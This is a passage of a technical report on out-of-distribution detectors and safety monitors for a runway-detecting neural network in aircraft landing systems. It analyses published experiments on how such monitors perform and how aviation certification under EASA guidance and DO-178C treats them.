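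Ferreira and colleagues say that the members of an ensemble should be good and independent, and that there should be enough of them. Independence is the hardest to achieve. Networks trained on the same 22 runways may all make the same mistake on a new one, and the ensemble would then show no disagreement.

Monte Carlo dropout runs one trained network several times on the same picture, switching off random parts each time so that the answers can differ. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used 50 runs per picture. If each run takes 30 milliseconds, as in the earlier hypothetical example, 50 runs one after another take 1.5 seconds, too long to check every video frame.

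The benefit of dropout depended on the number of classes. When the best results with and without dropout were compared, dropout helped on all nine test sets for a network with 200 classes, but made results worse on eight of the nine for CIFAR-10, which has ten. These experiments used classifiers, so they don't show whether dropout would help a network that recognises only runways.

### Conformal prediction

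Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set or range that has a stated chance of containing the true one. Developers set aside n labelled examples that they did not use for training and calculate an error for each, such as the distance in pixels between the predicted and true positions of a runway corner. They then take the k-th smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up and δ is the accepted failure rate. With 99 examples and δ = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 3 pixels, the method draws a circle with a radius of 3 pixels around each new prediction. Lin and colleagues give the guarantee as

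P(yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(xₙ₊₁)) ≥ 1 − δ

where C is the predicted range and yₙ₊₁ is the true answer for the new input.

The guarantee holds for any network, however inaccurate, but it requires exchangeable data, meaning that the 99 calibration examples and the new one must be equally probable in any order. If they are, and if no two errors are equal, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This argument fails for a foggy frame if the calibration frames were clear, because the foggy frame's error will probably rank near the top. It also fails for consecutive frames from one approach, because they share a runway and the weather.

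The same ranking turns any score into an OOD detector. If two of the 99 calibration frames have an energy at least as high as a new frame's, the new frame's p-value is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.03. Raising an alarm whenever the p-value is at most δ limits the false-alarm rate on exchangeable normal frames to δ, even if the score can't distinguish OOD frames from normal ones. It doesn't limit the miss rate, because the calibration set has no OOD frames.

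Coverage is also an average. A range could contain the true corner in 95% of clear frames and only 45% of hazy ones, and still reach 90% overall if a tenth of the frames are hazy. Developers can reduce this problem by calibrating separately for different conditions. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) compares each detected box only with normal boxes that are similar in size and touch the picture's border in the same way, which limits the false-alarm rate for each group. The paper's score is computed from the network's layers, but the same grouping would work for an output score.

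Adaptive conformal prediction, which Lin and colleagues use, drops the assumption of exchangeable data. After each step it updates the working failure rate:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here eₜ is 1 if the last range missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the update. A miss lowers δₜ, which widens the next range. The average failure rate approaches δ over time, whatever the data, but it can do so slowly. With δ = δ₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the bound after 1,000 steps still allows an average failure rate of 19%, and the failures could all come in a row. The method also needs the true answer after every step, which an aircraft that relies on its camera for position can't supply.

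### When a missed object leaves nothing to score

An object-detection network makes many predictions per picture, so an out-of-distribution detector has to score each box separately. *Dream-Box* (2025) describes how researchers do this with an energy score for each object. The network may draw a box around an unfamiliar object and give it a familiar label, in which case the detector can check that box's score. It may also miss the object and draw no box, which leaves the detector without a score to check.

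According to *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), one such method, VOS, aims only to ensure that any detected box contains a familiar object. The number of unfamiliar objects the network ignores depends largely on the confidence threshold and on the routine that removes overlapping boxes. In a driving test with the thresholds unchanged, VOS increased the number of boxes around unfamiliar objects by 25%, although that was not its purpose. The benchmark *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) counts overlooked objects as well as mislabelled ones, so a method can't score well just because the network ignored the difficult cases.

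A second model can check the network's boxes, but if it checks nothing else, it too will miss any object the network didn't box. In *SAM3-O2D2* (2026), the system rejects a box unless SAM3, a large image model, finds the same object in the same place. It rejected 5.00% of the boxes that counted as familiar and accepted 6.56% of the unfamiliar ones. Most of the rejected familiar boxes were mistakes by the first network, such as a wrong class. Only 0.27 of the 5.00 percentage points came from SAM3 failing to confirm a real object.

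A network trained only to find runways has not learned to draw a box around the digger on the closed runway. It may still draw an accurate, confident box around the runway, and this box gives no evidence of a problem to a detector that reads nothing else.

Missing boxes are easier to notice when the expected output is known. On final approach, one runway should be in view, so an empty output is grounds for an alarm. But an empty road is normal, so a car may need the second camera mentioned earlier to reveal a missed object. The detector can also read the candidate boxes before the confidence threshold removes them, which can reveal an object that the network detected with low confidence.

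A network that predicts corner positions has no softmax output. It outputs only eight coordinates for the four corners, unless its designers add an uncertainty estimate. An ensemble can provide one through the spread of its predictions. If five networks place a corner at horizontal positions 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102, the standard deviation is 1.6 pixels. This is close to the two-pixel error beyond which the calculated position can become badly wrong, so the detector needs a tight threshold on the spread.

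### Size, shape and path

Plausibility checks compare an output with facts about the scene. In a simple camera model, an object's width in pixels is its real width times the focal length (in pixels) divided by its distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a distance of one nautical mile, a 45-metre-wide runway appears about 24 pixels wide and a 23-metre-wide taxiway about 12, so an output 12 pixels wide would suggest that the network has found the taxiway instead of the runway. The check needs an independent estimate of distance, which may be missing if GPS has failed.

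The shape formed by the four corners can be checked without knowing the distance. If the runway's dimensions are known, the solver has eight corner coordinates and six unknowns, three for the aircraft's position and three for its orientation, which leaves two degrees of freedom. The solver can use its best estimate of position and orientation to calculate where the corners should appear, then measure how far the network's corners are from those points. A large difference means that the four corners are inconsistent with one another. But the check can miss errors that put the corners where they would appear from another position, because those errors leave no difference.

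Developers can also use data to learn which outputs are plausible. Ferreira and colleagues describe a method by Chen and colleagues that learns the usual size of boxes at different places in the picture and how their labels change between frames. Learned limits can reject a rare but correct box, for the same reason that limits on brightness can reject a picture the network handles well.

The Kalman filter already predicts the aircraft's position in the next frame. Software can convert this prediction into an expected corner position and compare it with the network's output. If the predicted corner is at column 500, with a combined standard deviation of 4 pixels, an output of 520 is five standard deviations away, and the system can reject it before updating the filter. This check catches sudden jumps but not steady errors. If the network has boxed the taxiway instead of the runway since the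 first frame, its boxes grow smoothly as the aircraft descends, and the filter's predictions follow the taxiway too.

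## Does the reading point change which errors are caught?

Most experiments so far test only one reading point, and they use different networks and data, so their results are hard to compare. Dario and colleagues ran monitors at several reading points in the same runway network, on the same images, and counted how many of the network's errors each monitor caught.

The network was YOLOv5-n, a reduced version of YOLOv5 suited to real-time use. Each of the 2,212 clean test pictures shows one of 79 runways that were not in the training data. A picture counted as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a box that didn't match it. Of the three monitors described in earlier sections, the domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude, the input monitor checks four image statistics, and the box monitor compares the logits behind each predicted box with the ranges that correct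 detections produced in training. The system rejects a picture if any monitor raises an alarm, so their order affects computing time but not the total number of rejections.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that depend on what the network gets wrong and not on how unusual the input is. Dario and colleagues simplified them for pictures that the system handles one at a time:

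- Safety gain is the share of all pictures on which the network is wrong and the monitor rejects the prediction.
- Residual hazard is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the prediction.
- Availability cost is the share on which the network is right and the monitor rejects the prediction anyway.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate. Without a monitor, the residual hazard equals that error rate, which was 0.202 on the clean pictures. With all three monitors, it fell to 0.105, with an availability cost of 0.311. Per 1,000 pictures, the system rejected 97 errors and 311 correct predictions, and accepted 105 errors and 487 correct predictions.

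These measures are shares of all pictures, so they differ from the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. Here the miss rate is 105 out of 202 errors (52%), and the false-alarm rate is 311 out of 798 correct predictions (39%). *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) also applies the three measures in its comparison of monitors for a car's perception system.

### Would random rejection do as well?

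A monitor that rejects pictures at random also has a safety gain, because the model got some of those pictures wrong. The domain monitor rejected 20.5% of the pictures (0.046 + 0.159). Random rejection at that rate would catch 20.5% of the errors, for a safety gain of 0.205 × 0.202, or 0.041. The last two columns of the table were calculated for this report from the paper's figures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Safety gain of random rejection | Errors among accepted pictures |
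|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 | 19.6% |
| Input | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 | 19.9% |
| Box | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 | 18.1% |
| Domain and input | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 0.070 | 19.5% |
| Domain and box | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 0.056 | 17.6% |
| Input and box | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.055 | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 | 17.7% |

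On clean pictures, only the box monitor was clearly better than chance. It caught about 88 errors, while rejecting the same number of pictures at random would catch 47 ± 6. The domain monitor caught about 102 errors, compared with 92 ± 8 expected by chance, and the input monitor caught about 91, compared with 85 ± 7. These margins are too narrow because they treat the pictures as independent, although many show the same runway.

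With all three monitors, the system let through about half as many errors as before, mainly because it let through far fewer pictures. Among the pictures it accepted, the error rate fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The domain and box monitors did just as well without the input monitor. The input monitor rejected another 13.1% of the pictures, and about 17.6% of those were errors, about the same share as among the pictures it did not reject.

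Unlike the other two, the domain monitor is meant to keep the network within the conditions it was designed for, so rejecting an input outside those conditions is correct by definition, even if the network's output was right. The availability cost of 0.159 therefore partly reflects how many test images lay outside the domain.

The input monitor's rejection rate is harder to justify. With the example cut-off of 1% mentioned earlier, its four ranges should together exclude at most 4% of pictures like those in the training set, but it rejected 19% of the clean test pictures. Some of the rejected pictures lay outside the operational design domain. Another likely cause is that 22 training runways are too few to show how much ordinary runways vary in colour, brightness and detail.

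### Corrupted pictures reverse the order

The team then corrupted the test pictures in five ways, each at three strengths. They left out the domain monitor because changing the pixels doesn't change the aircraft's recorded position or attitude. The table shows six of the fifteen settings.

| Corruption | Network's error rate | Input monitor: safety gain | Input monitor: availability cost | Box monitor: safety gain | Box monitor: availability cost |
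|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest noise | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.679 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Heaviest noise | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |
| Heaviest brightening | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.395 | 0.204 | 0.098 |
| Lightest fog | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.311 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| Heaviest fog | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.666 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |

Under the heaviest noise, the input monitor caught every error and the box monitor caught about one in seventeen. But the input monitor did this by rejecting every picture, including the 18.4% the network got right. Under the lightest noise, it rejected 99.8% of the pictures, though the network still got more than two thirds of them right.

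The input monitor accepted at least 1% of the pictures in nine of the fifteen settings. In those nine, its safety gain was never more than about 0.01 above that of random rejection, and in six of them it was lower. So the monitor could often identify a setting in which errors were common, but not which pictures the network would get wrong within any one setting.

Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the network's error rate, from 20.2% to 38.6%, but the input monitor rejected only 19.4% of the blurred pictures, hardly more than the 19.1% of clean ones. The box monitor did no better than random rejection on the blurred pictures either. Under the heaviest noise, it did much worse than random rejection. It rejected 13.2% of the pictures and achieved a safety gain of 0.047, while random rejection at that rate would have achieved 0.108.

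Which monitor is more useful therefore depends on how often the camera fails. The next table, again calculated from the published figures, gives the error rate among the pictures each monitor accepts when clean pictures are mixed with pictures under the heaviest noise.

| Share of noisy pictures | No monitor | Input monitor | Box monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.9% | 18.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 20.8% | 19.9% | 18.8% |
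| 1 in 10 | 26.3% | 19.9% | 25.0% |
| 1 in 2 | 50.9% | 19.9% | 52.8% |

The two monitors perform about equally well when one picture in 40 is noisy. If half the pictures are noisy, the box monitor is worse than having no monitor, because it removes a larger share of the correct predictions than of the errors.

Dario and colleagues argue that rejecting most corrupted pictures is acceptable because such corruptions are rare. That is reasonable for the corrupted pictures, but the input monitor also rejects correct predictions on 15% of clean pictures, which affects every flight. A better argument for the input monitor is that camera faults tend to last. A fault that affects one picture in 1,000 over a year might affect every picture during one approach, and a long run of wrong boxes is far more dangerous than the same number scattered over many flights.

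### Errors that leave no box

On the clean pictures, 86.9% of the network's boxes were correct (its precision), and it found 78.1% of the runways (its recall). Per 1,000 pictures, that makes 781 correct boxes and about 118 wrong ones, so at least 101 pictures had no box. This count is approximate because the published figures are slightly inconsistent. A recall of 78.1% implies errors on at least 21.9% of the pictures, but the published error rate is 20.2%.

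Every test picture contains a runway, so the network makes an error whenever it predicts no box. The box monitor checks the logits of each predicted box, so it has nothing to check in these pictures. It therefore could not catch roughly half of the network's errors, and its safety gain of 0.040 came from the other half.

Missing boxes may also explain the monitor's poor result under noise. If noise makes the network miss most runways, the monitor can reject only the pictures that still have a box, and the network is right on many of those.

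The one-line rule suggested earlier for the final approach, which rejects empty outputs, would have caught about 100 errors per 1,000 clean pictures without rejecting any correct predictions. The three monitors together caught 97 errors and rejected 311 correct predictions.

The landing system might not need the rule. Without a box, the software has nothing to crop and can't calculate a position from that frame, but a box around the taxiway gives the Kalman filter a wrong position that looks valid. The three measures count each as one error, so a monitor that caught only taxiway boxes could help the aircraft more than its safety gain suggests.

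### Unusual pictures and wrong predictions

The reversal between clean and corrupted pictures makes sense because unusual pictures are not always the ones the network gets wrong. Most of its errors on clean pictures involved ordinary brightness, colour and edges, so a check on those properties could catch few of them. Heavy noise made nearly every picture both unusual and hard for the network.

Guérin and colleagues tested this distinction in 54 scenarios, combining three collections of small photographs, nine kinds of out-of-distribution (OOD) data and two types of network. The OOD data covered new categories, changes in appearance, and adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes to a picture that make a network fail. Their simulated perfect OOD detector, described in the first section, still missed some of the network's errors. The same limit applies to any detector that aims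 only to recognise OOD data, whatever its reading point.

They also compared six real monitors. Two of them, the Mahalanobis distance and a box monitor called Outside-the-Box, used the activations of the last layer before classification. The other four were maximum softmax probability and energy, each with and without ReAct. They ran a statistical test on each pair of monitors across the 54 scenarios to see whether one was reliably better.

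Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of the network's errors, but it did not stand out at catching OOD pictures. ReAct's benefit was also clearer for catching errors. A team that chose a monitor from an OOD benchmark could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors. None of the six monitors reads the input directly, so the experiment can't show how an input-reading detector would rank. Guérin and colleagues also used the best possible threshold for each monitor that needed one, and choosing it requires labels that a designer wouldn't have for unforeseen inputs.

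In the same work, the team found an easy way to improve monitors that learn ranges from training data. They removed misclassified training pictures before fitting Outside-the-Box, because these pictures often have unusual activations that stretch the ranges. On average, the monitor then caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, and 68% of its alarms were correct, as before. Dario and colleagues fitted their own box monitor the same way. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, also evaluates monitors by the network's errors and notes that training sets usually contain some misclassified examples.

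### A different complaint about the same detectors

Li and colleagues criticise the same detectors, but judge them by whether they recognise pictures from a different distribution, whereas Guérin and colleagues judge them by whether they catch the network's errors.

The two views differ on photographs that contain several objects, which are common in ImageNet. Networks tend to make low-confidence predictions on these photographs because more than one label fits. Li and colleagues found that output-reading methods could hardly separate them from OOD photographs, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. They would count an alarm on an ordinary photograph of this kind as a mistake, whereas Guérin and colleagues would count it as a success whenever the network chose a wrong label. A landing network that cannot clearly distinguish a runway from a parallel taxiway presents a similar case, and most engineers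 would want the alarm.

Both standards count a confident answer on a new category as an error, because the network can't be right about a category it doesn't have. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet with the threshold set to accept 95% of normal pictures. Output-reading methods accepted more than 60% of OOD pictures on average. On pictures of striped textures, the networks' confidence was about the same as on normal pictures, so every output-reading method performed close to chance.

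Hidden layers have a related weakness. In one small experiment, the team trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dog activations largely overlapped with the cat activations, and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537.

For larger networks, the team trained a probe like the one in the crystal experiments to estimate the best possible result at that layer. On the hardest OOD set, the probe's AUROC stayed below 0.95 even for the largest network they tried. The Mahalanobis distance scored well below the probe, partly because it gave weight to irrelevant directions in the activations. Keeping only the useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing them required OOD examples, and directions that helped with one OOD set made detection worse on others, which is also the difficulty in choosing a layer.

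### Do detectors at different points complement each other?

Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors complement each other, because the combined safety gain nearly matches the sum of the separate ones. The separate gains add up to 0.127, and the combined gain is 0.097, or 76% of that.

Three monitors that rejected pictures at random would also pass this test. If each rejected pictures at the same rate as one of the real monitors, and independently of the other two, their separate gains would add up to 0.101 and their combined gain would be 0.086, or 85% of the sum. The combined gain is close to the sum whenever monitors rarely reject the same pictures, whether or not they are good at finding errors.

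The corruption test is better evidence that the two monitors, which use different data, catch different errors. The input monitor detected noise that the box monitor missed, while the box monitor found errors on clean pictures, where the input monitor was close to chance. However, combining them also keeps the input monitor's false alarms.

A second detector adds less when both use the same activations, because neither can recover information those activations have lost. Li and colleagues combined the Mahalanobis distance on the second-to-last layer with maximum softmax probability by adding their normalised scores. This improved detection of texture images for some networks but had no clear advantage on two other OOD sets. ViM, which also combines activations and logits, did not consistently beat the separate methods either.

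How a system combines detectors also matters. On the tissue pictures described earlier, Wisell and Sekeh averaged the scores of nine detectors and got an AUROC of 0.686, although the best detector alone reached 0.799. The detectors with reversed scores cancelled part of the signal from the good ones. Weighting the detectors by their performance on a labelled sample raised the AUROC to 0.787. In the system that Dario and colleagues built, no monitor can suppress another's alarm. This avoids the cancellation but also lets through every false alarm from a bad monitor.

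### A hidden-layer monitor in simulated driving

The runway experiment left out the hidden layers. *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring* (Chen and Wang, 2025), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology with Volvo Cars, gives figures in its results chapter only for a method that uses features from hidden layers, although its abstract describes a comparison with using training images directly. The thesis therefore doesn't show that the hidden-layer method is better.

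Chen and Wang generated 32,608 street scenes from seven maps in CARLA, a driving simulator, and trained a small YOLOv5 network on them. Their monitor measures the straight-line distance between the activations of the network's feature-extracting layers and the centre of the training data. The car would use the same activations to detect objects, which avoids calculating them twice.

Pictures from one simulated town, Town10, lay at distances of about 180 to 200, those from the other towns at about 220 to 260, and unrelated photographs, such as pictures of animals, at about 260 to 280. Chen and Wang suggest a threshold of about 240, which treats many pictures from the other towns as foreign. This is an odd choice because they say the network trained on all seven maps.

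They also added two kinds of noise at more than 20 levels. As the noise increased, the distance grew and the overlap between predicted and true objects shrank. Hidden-layer distance seems to track the damage from noise, unlike the logits in the runway experiment. But stronger noise affects both quantities, so, as with the runway input monitor, the score can rise with the noise without indicating which of two equally noisy pictures the network will get wrong.

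Another test used noisy pictures with distances around the threshold, between 235 and 245. Removing the pictures that the monitor flagged raised the average overlap from 0.0284 to 0.0354. Chen and Wang present this as a 24.6% improvement, but both values are far below the 0.7 that Dario and colleagues require of a correct box, so the network was almost useless on these pictures before and after the removal. The thesis shows that unrelated photographs are easy to separate from street scenes by their activations, but gives little evidence about borderline cases.

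### What a fair comparison would need

The runway experiment can't separate the effect of the reading point from the effect of the method. It tested only four image statistics at the input and one set of ranges on the logits at the output. A better input method might have caught errors on clean pictures, and a better output method, such as an ensemble, might have detected the noise.

On clean pictures, the input monitor rejected 19.1% and the box monitor 10.6%, so their thresholds explain part of the difference in lost availability. Setting the thresholds so that every monitor rejects the same share of clean pictures would remove this effect. The test should also include semantic shift, since none of the fifteen corruptions adds a new object to the runway.

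Another approach is to keep the method fixed and change only the data it receives. *Trust Your Generator* (2024) describes a suitable design for image classifiers, in which a single learned monitor receives the original picture, the classifier's activations, and a picture that a second network generates from those activations. If the classifier gets the original wrong, the generated picture should look different from it. Developers can remove one input at a time and measure how many errors the monitor then misses. This tests each input's value more directly than comparing unrelated methods does.

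The monitor in that design learns from examples of failure, including blurred pictures, new kinds of object and adversarial attacks. It can therefore show which source is most useful for failures the developers have already collected, but the ranking might differ for other failures.

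## What does aviation certification require of neural networks?

An authority such as EASA or the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the landing network, with or without a detector, before it can fly on a certified aircraft. Both authorities have long-standing methods for approving ordinary software, but those methods depend on a written reason for each part of the program, which a network doesn't have.

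### Requirements, code and coverage

DO-178C is the main standard for airborne software. RTCA, a US standards body, published it in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes the same text as ED-12C. EASA and the FAA accept it as a way to show that software complies with the law, though it is not a law itself.

Under DO-178C, developers break the system requirements down into detailed software requirements, then write code to meet them. They record the links between these so that a reviewer can trace any requirement to its code and tests, and any line of code back to its requirement.

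Structural coverage analysis looks for code that has no such reason to exist. Developers write tests from the requirements, run them and measure which parts of the program ran. The standard has three grades of coverage:

- Statement coverage means that every statement ran at least once.
- Decision coverage adds that every decision came out both true and false.
- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) adds that each condition inside a decision changed the outcome on its own.

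Suppose a program warns the crew when the aircraft is below 200 feet and the runway is unconfirmed. MC/DC requires three tests: one with both conditions true, in which the warning should sound, and two in which a different condition is false each time, in which it should not. If a block of code hasn't run after all the tests, a test or a requirement is missing, or the block shouldn't be there.

A neural network passes this analysis almost immediately. Its code is a few loops that multiply and add, and in a ReLU network the picture affects only one decision, whether an activation is negative. A single runway picture runs every statement and almost certainly produces both outcomes of that decision. Coverage measures the code, but what the network learned is in its weights, so the developers could replace the trained weights with random numbers and still get 100% coverage from a network that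 can't find a runway.

DO-178C also requires developers to verify parameter data items, which are data that influence a program's behavior. Developers can check a table of runway lengths against a survey, but they have no such reference for the individual weights of a neural network.

More testing doesn't solve this under DO-178C. Valentin and colleagues point out that the standard treats testing as only one part of verification, because tests can't show that errors are absent. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) is one of several works that consider existing standards such as DO-178 insufficient for AI-based systems, because development now starts from data rather than requirements.

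DO-178C does not require an OOD detector or specify where in a network a detector should read from. It does describe a role that a detector might fill, and that role depends on how the standard grades failures.

### How the severity of a failure sets the rigour

Engineers first ask what would happen if a function failed. The worst plausible effect sets the development assurance level, from A for the most severe to E for no safety effect. The table gives the usual scheme for large aeroplanes. Its last column comes from EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, March 2024).

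| Worst effect of a failure | Target rate per flight hour | Level | Coverage | Will EASA accept a learned component at first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | MC/DC | No |
| Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, some serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ | B | Decision | No |
| Major: significant loss of margin, heavier workload | 10⁻⁵ | C | Statement | Only with supervised learning |
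| Minor: slight loss of margin | 10⁻³ | D | None | Yes |

The target rates apply to whole systems. Engineers don't give software its own failure rate, since a program with a bug fails every time the same conditions recur. The level instead determines how much work the developers do and how much of it other people check.

For the landing system, a wrong position that goes unnoticed close to the ground could be catastrophic. Losing the position may only be major, provided the crew notices and can break off the approach. DO-178C lets designers use this difference through safety monitoring, in which an independent monitor detects wrong outputs and withholds them. The monitored software then has to meet only the level set for losing the function, while the monitor has to meet the higher level set for an unnoticed wrong output.

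EASA does not currently let developers lower a network from Level A to Level C by guarding it with a Level A OOD detector, although this looks like an ideal use for one. Its concept paper states that "no assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents". On a plain reading, a network whose wrong answers could be catastrophic stays at Level A however good its detector is, and EASA will not accept a Level A network yet. The agency plans to revisit the limit once it has more experience. The monitors in the runway experiment would not have qualified anyway, since all three together missed about half of the network's errors.

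The table's last column matters for detectors as well as networks. Supervised learning uses labelled examples, such as pictures with the runway corners marked, and unsupervised learning uses unlabelled ones. EASA limits components based on unsupervised learning to Level D because methods for checking them are less mature. A detector built from an autoencoder trained on normal pictures learns without labels. If EASA treated it as a separate learned component, it could reach only Level D, while the network it guards could reach Level C. A limit on bank angle involves no learning, so the Level D limit would not apply to it.

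### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Nobody can trace a neural network's individual weights to requirements, so EASA asks for evidence about the data and the training. It calls this learning assurance, which it defines as all the "planned and systematic actions" that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements, work on new data and be robust.

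Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down the left side and tests coming up the right. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software, bent the V into a W in a joint project that ended in 2020. A follow-up report by Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, sets out the steps. For the landing network they would go roughly like this:

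1. Engineers derive requirements for the network from those for the landing system.
2. They collect, label and prepare pictures of runways, and split them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They choose candidate designs, error measures and a training method.
4. They train the network, usually many times, and pick one version.
5. They evaluate that version on the test set and study where it fails.
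6. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. They verify the converted version, including its speed, memory use and accuracy.
8. They check independently that the data met the requirements and that the team used it correctly.
9. They verify the requirements for the whole system.

The middle peak of the W is step 5, where a conventional project might stop checking the model. Steps 6 and 7 are needed because the model on the aircraft differs slightly from the one the team trained. Conversion may round the weights, for example, which could change the activations slightly and shift the scores of a detector that reads them. Developers would then have to recheck the detector's threshold on the aircraft's hardware.

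EASA's guidance covers only models that are frozen at the time of approval, so it would not cover the test-time detectors described earlier that keep learning from incoming data.

### Why the guarantee depends on the input

CoDANN II uses Daedalean's traffic detector as its example instead of the landing system. The detector searches camera pictures for other aircraft so that the crew or an automatic system can avoid them. Cima and colleagues discuss OOD detection as part of the safety assessment, alongside uncertainty estimates and the tracking software that follows an aircraft from frame to frame. They call checking that the input fits the distribution identified during development "an essential prerequisite to guarantee performance on unseen data".

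The reason is mathematical. If a network makes errors on a share ê of n independent test pictures, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true error rate is no higher than

ê + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

This is Hoeffding's inequality, one of the simplest generalisation bounds. The runway network of Dario and colleagues was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 clean pictures. With δ = 0.05 the added term is 2.6 percentage points, so the bound is 22.8%. As before, shared runways make the true margin wider. The bound applies only to new pictures from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover the noisy pictures. Under the heaviest noise, the same network was wrong on 81.6% of them.

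On this view, a detector's job is to alert the system when the guarantee no longer applies. This is narrower than catching errors, because the 22.8% figure already allows for the network's mistakes on ordinary pictures.

Traffic detection also shows why a check on the input can be hard to replace. An empty sky is normal for a traffic detector, so if haze hides an approaching aircraft, a monitor that checks only the final bounding boxes cannot detect the problem.

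CoDANN II sets no requirements for applicants. According to its disclaimer, it should not be treated as binding advice or as a sign of what EASA will approve later. CoDANN II emphasizes the input data, though a detector can also assess the input indirectly from the network's layers.

### One domain inside another

The concept paper treats the network as one part of what EASA calls an AI/ML constituent, which also contains the ordinary software that prepares the data and cleans up the result. In the landing system, the constituent could include the resizing step, the network and the routine that removes overlapping boxes.

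EASA defines operating conditions at two levels. The *operational domain* applies to the whole system and covers conditions such as geography and weather. The *operational design domain* refines these conditions for the constituent and can add sensor properties. EASA's examples include brightness, contrast and the blur that vibration causes in a camera.

The network's limits need not match those of the system it belongs to. Developers may set stricter weather limits for the network than for the landing system, which then has to work without the camera in weather that is within its own limits but outside the network's. Occasionally a limit is wider for the network, because training on a broader range improves its performance. The allowed range of one quantity can also depend on another. For example, the allowed height on an approach depends on the distance to the runway.

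Under these definitions, a check that earlier sections called an OOD monitor can become a check on the operational design domain. Dario and colleagues count their check on brightness, saturation, entropy and edges as an OOD monitor because their domain limits cover only the aircraft and its surroundings. If developers include brightness and blur in the operational design domain, as EASA suggests, the same four measurements become a check on the domain, and the drone with tape over its lens would also be outside it.

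### The objectives on monitoring

Several of EASA's numbered objectives directly concern detectors. The table quotes the central words of each. EASA abbreviates "out-of-distribution" as "OoD" and "operational design domain" as "ODD".

| Objective | EASA's words | What the monitor or requirement concerns |
|---|---|---|
| DA-02 | "detection of OoD input data" | Input |
| EXP-04 | "an indication of the level of confidence in the AI/ML constituent output" | Output |
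| EXP-05 | "monitor that its inputs are within the specified ODD boundaries" | Input |
| EXP-06 | "monitor that its outputs are within the specified operational AI/ML constituent performance boundaries" | Output |
| EXP-07 | "within the specified operational level of confidence" | Output |

DA-02 comes closest to requiring an OOD detector. It lists the requirements an applicant should write down for the constituent, and it separates OOD detection from monitoring of the operational design domain. Limits on height and bank angle alone would therefore not satisfy both.

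EXP-05 covers inputs "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". Checking the range is simple, since a brightness of 0.80 is either inside the limits or not. The distribution requirement is harder to interpret, because a single frame doesn't have a distribution. EASA may want a score for how well each frame resembles the training data, or a comparison between a long run of frames and the training set. The comparison would detect a camera that is slowly getting dirty, but might come too late for a digger on the runway. The per-frame score is the more likely reading for an onboard detector, because elsewhere in the paper EASA treats slow drift as something for the applicant to study in recorded data. An applicant would still benefit from settling the question with the agency early.

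A monitor for EXP-06 can't measure the network's accuracy directly, because nobody knows the true position of the runway corners during an approach. It has to use indirect signs, such as the plausibility checks described earlier. For EXP-04, EASA accepts a confidence level based on measurements or on an estimate of uncertainty, but doesn't specify a particular score, such as softmax probabilities or ensembles.

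These objectives specify what the monitor must assess, but not where the detector must get its data. A Mahalanobis distance on the network's activations is a way to detect unusual inputs, so an applicant could offer it for DA-02 or EXP-05, though it could miss anomalies in information that the layers have discarded. "Output" in these objectives means the output of the whole constituent, after the clean-up routine. Logits and hidden layers are inside the constituent, so a check on the final boxes or corners is the most literal way to address EXP-06.

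EASA also wants crew training and procedures to cover what the monitors may report (EXP-18), and warnings of unsafe conditions to arrive in time for the crew to respond (EXP-19). The recorded data include the results of the input, output and confidence monitors (EXP-08). If developers reuse an approved network in another installation, for another application, with new development tools or on a new computer, they can carry over some of the earlier evidence. But the monitoring and recording objectives (EXP-04 to EXP-09) apply again in all four cases.

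### An extra layer for what remains unexplained

EASA expects some applicants to be unable to meet every objective on learning assurance and explainability. It lets them cover the remaining risk through "safety risk mitigation". One suggested method is to monitor the constituent's output in real time and, when something looks wrong, make the AI-based system passive and switch to a conventional backup. Another is to let the crew turn the function off.

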